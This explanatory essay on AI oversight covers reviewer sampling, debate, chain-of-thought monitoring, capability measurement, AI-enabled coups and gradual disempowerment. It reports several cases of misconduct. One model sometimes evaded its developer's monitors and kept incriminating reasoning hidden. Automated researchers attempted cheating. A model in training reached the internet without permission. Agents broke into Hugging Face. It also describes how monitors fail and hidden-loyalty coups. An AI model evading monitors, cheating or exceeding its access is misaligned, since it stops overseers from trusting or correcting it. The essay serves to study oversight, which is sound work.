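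The chance that they catch any particular harmful action is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The chance that they catch at least one of the 20 is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.016)^20 ≈ 0.28

They catch something on about 28% of days. On the other days, their report looks just like that of a company whose agents did no harm.

Training the reviewers better would hardly help, since even perfect reviewers would catch only 0.4 a day. Inspecting more actions would help, but the present 2,000 already take 33 hours at one minute each, a day's work for about four people. Inspecting 90% of the actions would take nearly 190 people. Green similarly says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who oversee software like Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

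False alarms make the work worse. If the reviewers flag 1% of the harmless actions, they will raise about 20 false alarms a day, or more than 60 for each harmful action they catch. Their manager might understandably start ignoring the alarms.

Now suppose the company installs a software filter that selects the 2,000 most suspicious actions for inspection, and 18 of the 20 harmful ones are among them. The same reviewers, with the same skill, catch 18 × 0.8 = 14.4 a day.

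| What the reviewers inspect | Harmful actions among the 2,000 | Harmful actions caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| A random sample, with perfect reviewers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The choice of a filter that finds 90% of harmful actions | 18 | 14.4 |
| The choice of a filter that finds 10% of them | 2 | 1.6 |

Reviewers catch 45 times as many harmful actions with the filter, and they now depend on it. If the agents begin to do harm of a kind the filter was not built to recognise, the filter's success rate might drop from 90% to 10%. The reviewers would then catch only 1.6 harmful actions a day, and it would look to them as though the agents had become safer.

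The company could guard against this by reserving 500 of the 2,000 inspections for a random sample of the actions the filter did not flag. This is worth doing, but it would reveal problems slowly. If the filter failed completely, reviewers would find a harmful action in the sample about once every 12 days on average. If the filter kept working and missed its usual two a day, they would find one of those misses about every four months. Planting harmful test actions gives faster results, but it only shows whether the filter recognises the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

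The filter is likely to be another AI model, so people would be relying on one model to find another's errors. The figures also hold only if inspection comes before the harm is permanent.

### Where human review works

Human review can still be useful. Gaube and colleagues say that finding errors depends on whether people can detect them at all, whether the particular overseer is able to, and whether the available interventions work. Breast screening does well on all three conditions.

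In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which radiologists read with AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. To check whether they had also missed more cancers, the researchers counted those that came to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's test for AI-supported screening being no worse than standard screening. Readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

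The trial shows that trained people and software can work together safely in the right setting. It is much stronger evidence than the small experiments on automation bias because it was large, randomised and set in a real screening programme. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial does not isolate the radiologists' contribution. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

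A mammogram does not change while the radiologist studies it, so she can take her time. She also has years of training and the authority to disagree with the software. If she calls a healthy woman back, further tests can correct the mistake before anyone operates. A missed cancer is harder to put right, so counting the cancers that appear between screening rounds is very important, because the hospital can learn from them what its readers missed.

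Green acknowledges a case in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Such cases are evidence that people don't always defer to a machine, but they don't show that an agency can rely on its staff to override a machine's errors.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of review to the risk. A person would take part in individual decisions where real-time judgement can prevent harm, but would only monitor a low-risk system and step in when something looks wrong. They want reviewers to have rigorous training and enough authority to challenge the system's output. The proposal is conceptual and rests on no experiment, and they concede that review can cause dangerous delay in an emergency. Delay is also a problem when an agent can finish a task in seconds. The company using it must either make it wait for approval, and lose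 much of the reason for using it, or let it act and review the action later.

### Reviewing the decision to use the system

Green proposes moving the main burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Before a government agency used an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm suits the task and improves human decisions, and that any planned human oversight will work. The agency would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail at the first stage, no matter how many people the agency assigned to oversee it.

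Under this rule, the company with 100,000 actions a day would have to disclose that its reviewers catch 0.32 out of 20 harmful actions and explain why anyone should accept that, instead of just saying that a human is in the loop.

A strict version could do harm by blocking a flawed algorithm that would still improve on officials working without one, who are also inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. Green allows for this by asking whether the algorithm improves human decisions, but an agency may struggle to produce good evidence of that before anyone has used the system. Approval also needs people who can judge the evidence. The World Economic Forum points out that the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

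Approving a model once is also not enough. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Staff had not noticed the weakness in routine use. Like the radiologist who sees one scan at a time, they need a colleague who checks results across many patients and can get the model withdrawn.

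## Overseeing systems more capable than the overseer

Hiring more reviewers can help a company whose staff cannot inspect 100,000 actions a day, but it won't help if no reviewer can tell whether an action is harmful. A frontier model may write a program that takes a specialist weeks to check, and a later model may produce work that no specialist can check unaided. The overseer then has to rely on tools, many of which are AI systems themselves.

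Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both this problem and methods of solving it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiments, people worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an often unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. People can therefore get useful help from a model they cannot fully trust, at least while they can still spot some of its mistakes.

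Some methods break a hard question into easier ones that a person can answer. Others train a model on human judgements and then use it to judge stronger models. In debate, two models argue against each other.

### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed debate in 2018. Suppose a manager has to decide whether a long program contains a hidden fault, and she doesn't know enough about code to judge for herself. A debate would go like this:

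1. She assigns one model to argue that the program is sound and another to argue that it is faulty.
2. Each model states its case, reads its opponent's case and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. She reads the transcript and decides which model has won.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner, so the models learn to argue in whatever way wins.

The manager cannot search the whole program, but the model that claims to have found a fault has to say where it is. She then needs to judge only one short passage, and she can read the other model's explanation of why it is harmless.

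Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend to the judge than false ones. In that case, the model with the true answer usually wins, and training rewards honesty. Otherwise, training rewards persuasive lying, and the judge may become more confident in a wrong answer than she would have been without help.

There is some reason to accept the assumption, since a liar has to keep its whole story consistent against an opponent that knows as much as it does, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. But a dishonest model might make an argument too long and tangled for its opponent to find the flaw. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on when debate can withstand such "obfuscated arguments". The two models might also cooperate to deceive the judge, or one position might be easier to argue for, whether or not it is true.

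Experiments suggest that having an opponent helps the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In several earlier studies, the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors came from consultants obscuring relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out. A person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's advice is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

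### Oversight across a gap in ability

Even if debate helps, it may stop helping once the debaters are far more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with this gap in capability. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer, the "Guard", and its opponent, the "Houdini".

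They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If a Guard has rating G and a Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, since a model may be better at detecting deception than at deceiving. They measured general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and estimated how a model's rating in each game changes with its general ability. They expected the rating not to improve until a model is capable enough to play, then to rise steadily, and to level off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

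They also worked out the theory of what they call nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This can still be better than having the weakest model oversee the strongest directly.

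The table gives their estimates for a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers discuss who among them is secretly eliminating the others, and vote that player out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two models is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
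| Backdoor Code | Tell whether another model has hidden something in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, in a story narrated by a third model | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, debate's success rate of 51.7% means the judge gains almost nothing from it, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, but the rates aren't directly comparable, because random players almost never win the other three.

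The effect of ability on ratings is more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, but more capable Houdinis gained by producing a working program more often, not by hiding what they had done better. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

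The percentages deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues used 14 models, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025. The weakest and strongest were only 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any pair tested. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four collections, and the Houdinis were deceptive because they had been instructed to be. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, both as overseers and as systems to oversee. The more durable finding is that success generally falls as the gap widens, at a rate that depends heavily on the task.

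Newer experiments show that the effect of debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. This complicates plans to save human time by using a trusted but weaker model as the judge.

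Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made those of stronger judges about 3% worse. This may be because a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed answer than to pick a winner between two sophisticated arguments. However, both models may agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would then hear no argument against it.

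All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed those answers to score the judges. But an overseer needs the method most when nobody knows the answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank the methods for deployed agents.

### Reading a model's reasoning

An overseer can also read what a model writes while it works. Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a model plans to do something harmful, the plan may appear there, and a person or another model can catch it before it is carried out.

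*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. About 40 researchers signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and recommended monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also asked developers to consider how their design decisions might affect monitoring.

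A model's written reasoning is informative because the model may need it to reach an answer. Someone multiplying two long numbers usually has to write down the intermediate steps, and a reader can see from them how she got her answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that models also need written steps for tasks that are hard enough. It proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer. Developers could lose either quality by changing how they reward models in training or by building models that do more of their reasoning internally.

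In 2025, models' written reasoning already left out some of what influenced their answers. Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but an overseer cannot assume that it is complete.

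OpenAI was still optimistic in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. A model with little control over that text is less likely to be able to keep an intention out of it.

By September OpenAI was more worried. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

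OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Both results can be true, but as a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, an overseer has less evidence about whether it is behaving well for the right reasons or only because the tests gave it no reason to misbehave.

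*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had himself co-written the 2025 warning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs the same internal layers repeatedly, which allows more computation before the model writes anything. Some critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

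In later OpenAI research, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first ability, and later stages of training could improve the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

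In those circumstances, a developer can't safely treat a clean chain of thought as proof of good conduct. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers would also need to establish which dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Losing the ability to monitor a model also matters after an accident. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

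### When the measuring instruments fall behind

An overseer needs to know roughly how capable a system is before deciding how closely to watch it. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, provides one of the best-known measures, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model itself may not take that long.

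To calculate the figure, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This requires some tasks that the model usually fails. If the model can do nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate the crossing point precisely.

METR reached that point in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February, it gave a time horizon confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%,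 and earlier models' by less. On 8 May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The scale is also uneven at shorter task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a government used task length in hours to set the capability threshold at which stronger safeguards apply, it could misjudge how close a model was to crossing it.

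In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but someone has to design them, and estimating how long they take people is slow and expensive.

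Capability measurements may also make models look more capable than they are. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and he cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. But even if Naam is right, overseers still can't tell from the headline number whether a model is dangerous or merely good at tests.

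### When AI does the checking

If people cannot keep up, developers might have AI do the safety research as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again.

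They scored each method by the share of the safety gap it closed, where the gap is the distance between the model's original score on public tests and a perfect score. For example, raising a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap. Claude's best methods closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. These methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

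For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic treats the comparison mainly as evidence that AI could find promising methods for people to refine.

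In another test, which was closer to overseeing a more capable system, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one, at least for faults a test can measure. Some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

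The automated researchers sometimes cheated. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of their work, and it detected attempted cheating in 39, or 2.4%. The true total would be about 43 if Opus 4.8 detected 90% of the transcripts with cheating, and 78 if it detected half. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehaviour still tend to appear in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not hold for future models, and OpenAI's results for Astra suggest the same.

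Accepting the study's results requires trusting that the tests measure the right things, that the written reasoning is informative, and that the monitor does not share the faults of the models it checks. According to Exame, the AI Security Institute has warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A developer could reduce this risk by using monitors from other companies and having people examine a sample of the cases the monitors cleared, but people can only do this well for work they can still judge.

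AI still makes some judgements badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been faster in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Deciding what to test for and judging whether a safety argument is good are closer to philosophy than to coding.

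OpenAI's current monitoring keeps people at the end of a chain of automated checks. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes software that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that review its reasoning and actions, and agents that decide whether a person needs to intervene. When OpenAI replayed the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the system raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the agents had broken in. This test is weaker evidence than a real incident in September, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran the test. In the September incident, a model in training reached the internet without permission. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

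Eighteen minutes was fast enough for that incident, but oversight has to keep working as models improve. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the case in which every new round of oversight carries the same probability p of permanent failure. The chance of having kept control falls to one half after

log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

rounds. With a 10% risk each time, it falls below half by the seventh round. With a 1% risk, that takes 69. Nobody yet has a trustworthy estimate of p for a frontier model, and it might change from one generation to the next.

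### Who would hold the tools

Suppose researchers solve all these problems, so that debate reliably favours the truth, monitors detect every dangerous plan, and tests show exactly what a model can do. Whoever holds these tools would then have good information, help in understanding it, enough time to act and a way of stopping the system. Those are four of the five conditions for a society's oversight, but only the people with the tools would meet them.

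Those people now mostly work for developers. OpenAI's alerts go to its own responders, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators such as METR have only the access that company policy allows. A technical advance could make these arrangements much safer without letting anyone else challenge what a developer decides to do with its model. The same advance would also help a dictator who commands his country's most capable AI system, since a perfect monitor would alert him whenever the system was about to disobey him.

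## Oversight by some people and oversight by humanity

People who want humans to stay in charge of AI can mean quite different things. In late 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though the American broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement from their talks included this. Having an officer approve each strike might be enough to honour the agreement. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. An officer who approves strikes could do little to prevent that. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah calls for a formal voice for countries that have no frontier developers.

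At least three separate claims are involved here:

- **Operator oversight:** some person can correct the system.
- **Public oversight:** the people whom the system affects can correct whoever commands it.
- **Human influence:** people in general keep their influence over where society is going.

Suppose a company called Acme owns the world's most capable AI system, and its engineers have solved every technical safety problem. The system tells Acme's directors the truth, does what they ask and stops when they tell it to. Acme then has complete operator oversight, but its directors may answer to nobody else, like a dictator who understands his own AI system perfectly.

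Human influence can also exist without public oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a scale of human agency on which 0 means that people have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and 1 means that they have a great deal. The scale does not specify how people share that influence. If Acme's directors decided everything, the world might still score above 0 because the directors are human, but nobody else could correct them.

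### Seizing power with an obedient system

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They may overthrow one that badly mistreats the population they come from, or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. A government that replaced them with machines could escape both restraints.

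In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how somebody might exploit this. They describe three ways that future AI able to replace soldiers, officials and experts could help a small group take power.

A powerful AI system could be openly loyal to a few people. A head of state might buy Acme's AI system to run the army and have it follow his personal orders rather than the law. If he then ordered an attack on parliament, no unit would refuse.

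A system's loyalty could also be hidden. Acme's chief executive might sell the army a system that passes every test and obeys the generals for years, until he tells it to stop obeying them. The generals would believe they had operator oversight when he actually had it. If the system helped train its successors, it could give them the same loyalty, and engineers who had no part in the plot might approve them as safe.

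Finally, Acme could keep its best system to itself. A few executives or officials would then have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, weapons designers and political strategists, while their opponents had only older systems. Developers already restrict some models for good reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Such restrictions reduce misuse by outsiders but leave insiders with abilities nobody else has.

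Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on what future systems might be able to do. There are also reasons to think such a coup would be hard. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that more than 2 billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of GDP. Acme would have to grow far larger than any present company to outspend a large state. But someone who already commands the state's army doesn't need to outspend the state, and Hadshar thinks advanced AI could allow power to become much more concentrated than it has ever been.

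Developers could also train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, as the soldiers refused to in 1991. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards once they became inconvenient. It considers the problem neither clearly easy nor clearly impossible to solve. Somebody also has to decide which orders the systems should refuse. If Acme's directors decide, they can exempt themselves, so an outside body would have to approve the rules and be able to check that Acme had not changed them.

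A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. Acme's directors do not face this risk because their system is assumed to be safe, but real plotters could never be sure of that. The risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones would expose everybody to a takeover by AI as well as by people.

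### Losing influence without a coup

Now suppose nobody at Acme wants to rule. A court has ordered the company to sell copies of its system to anyone at a fair price, and each copy obeys its buyer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues think these parts of society serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. More importantly, none of them has ever been able to run without people. They think the importance of this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without people.

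Most people can buy things because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other work. AI might be able to do that other work as well. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. In the milder version of this scenario, people grow richer but their share of the economy keeps shrinking. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is rich overall.

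Ideas have always needed people to believe them and pass them on. An idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems wrote and circulated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without a healthy community behind it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, their accounts became training data for later models, and users could then easily get other companies' models to behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

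Governments educate their citizens and give them rights partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not show that such a government would inevitably ignore its citizens. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

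All this can happen without Acme's system disobeying anyone. A retailer tells its copy to cut costs, and the copy replaces the staff. A publisher asks for stories that people will find hard to put down, and its copy writes them. A tax office asks for faster assessments, and its copy writes rules so complicated that no official can apply them without its help. Each buyer gets what it asked for and can switch its copy off at any time, but a retailer that did so would lose customers to competitors that kept theirs.

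One part of society may not be able to rescue the others. A government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. That would keep people from going hungry, but it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

The change might begin before AI can replace anyone entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want while people still have jobs in them. This is a conjecture about society that records of individual conversations cannot confirm.

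### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed but admittedly rough critique, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do, governments can tax them. People with money would also still decide which films and news were worth making.

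The critic finds it even harder to see how the people at the top could lose their power if AI did what they wanted. A few dozen people run the United States, China and the leading AI companies. They could ask a truthful AI whether their rivalry was about to make them lose everything, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. The critic therefore thinks obedient AI would probably leave a few people with extreme power rather than disempower everyone. The critic guesses that obedient AI is about a tenth as likely to disempower everyone as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is to occur.

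In his reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argues that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Another defender of the argument adds that someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses her pension might starve. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Kulveit also doubts that the people formally in charge would stay in charge in practice. British officials still collect tax in the king's name, but he has very little say over how much they collect or how the government spends it. An AI system that serves a government or company might treat that institution's nominal head the same way.

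A commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power through slow drift. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. If AI followed the same pattern, it would first take some countries by force, which is much closer to a conventional story of AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

The same commenter thinks persuasion may be a better comparison. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who argued against its privileges, because he was much wittier than anyone who defended them. People might likewise give up power because AI systems wrote the most engaging arguments for doing so. But AI could also easily make the case for keeping power entertaining, and people might prefer to hear it.

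Whether obedient AI would help people coordinate is also disputed. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a member of Kulveit's team doubts that giving everybody a copy of Acme's system as a personal representative would be enough, but he is uncertain. He thinks it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter. AI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they could not withdraw. Representation might also be very unequal, with a citizen who has one copy negotiating against a company that can afford a million.

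Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their scenario, each change makes the next more likely, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible, given how often people have fought over new technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

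This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider why people might fail to stop it: companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and a state with AI surveillance could break up protests before they grew. These are reasons to think resistance could fail, but they do not show that it would. They also suggest that resistance has a better chance while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers.

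People may also hope that the law will protect them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will still be able to vote, and that they could ban AI from critical sectors or license AI-run companies based on their record. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Voters might elect a parliament that no longer had a practical way to refuse its AI advisers' recommendations.

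*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry. It models a bargain between people and an AI that wants some of the resources they have. Roughly, legal rights are enough to protect people only while

dependence of the AI on people + cost to the AI of a conflict > share of resources that people need

Suppose, with invented figures, that people need 5% of all resources and that the AI would lose 2% by fighting them. People are safe only if the AI depends on them for something worth more than the remaining 3%. Economic growth helps by reducing the share they need, but automation reduces the AI's dependence on them, eventually to nothing. Laws that remained binding after people lost their bargaining power would still protect them, according to the paper, but it is hard to say what would keep those laws binding.

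Acme's system does not want resources for itself, so the model does not apply to it directly. But the model could apply to Acme's directors if they no longer needed anyone else's work and wanted what other people had.

The critics therefore make a fairly strong case that obedient AI would leave some people in power. But that would do little for public oversight, because the rest of humanity has no way of correcting Acme's directors, whether they keep control of events or eventually lose it too.

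### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle, a common starting point in democratic theory, holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it. Medieval lawyers had a similar maxim, that what touches all must be approved by all.

Taken literally, the principle gives far too many people a vote. Robert Nozick imagined a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her choice matters a great deal to all four men, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, the principle would give practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything.

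A narrower version would give people a say only in decisions that expose them to serious harm from which they have a right to be protected. The rejected suitors had no right to the marriage, but people have a right not to die in an epidemic that somebody else's AI system helped to start. On this version, Acme's directors could set their prices without consulting the world, but they could not decide on their own to release a system that might help people make a deadly pathogen, because that would put everyone at risk.

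The principle doesn't specify how eight billion people could have a say. The most familiar answer is that states should represent them. Ohemeng-Boamah argues in the Mail & Guardian that most African countries use frontier models rather than produce them, yet may suffer more than their share of the resulting fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He wants these countries to use the United Nations to press for a formal voice, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and independent evaluators with real access to the models.

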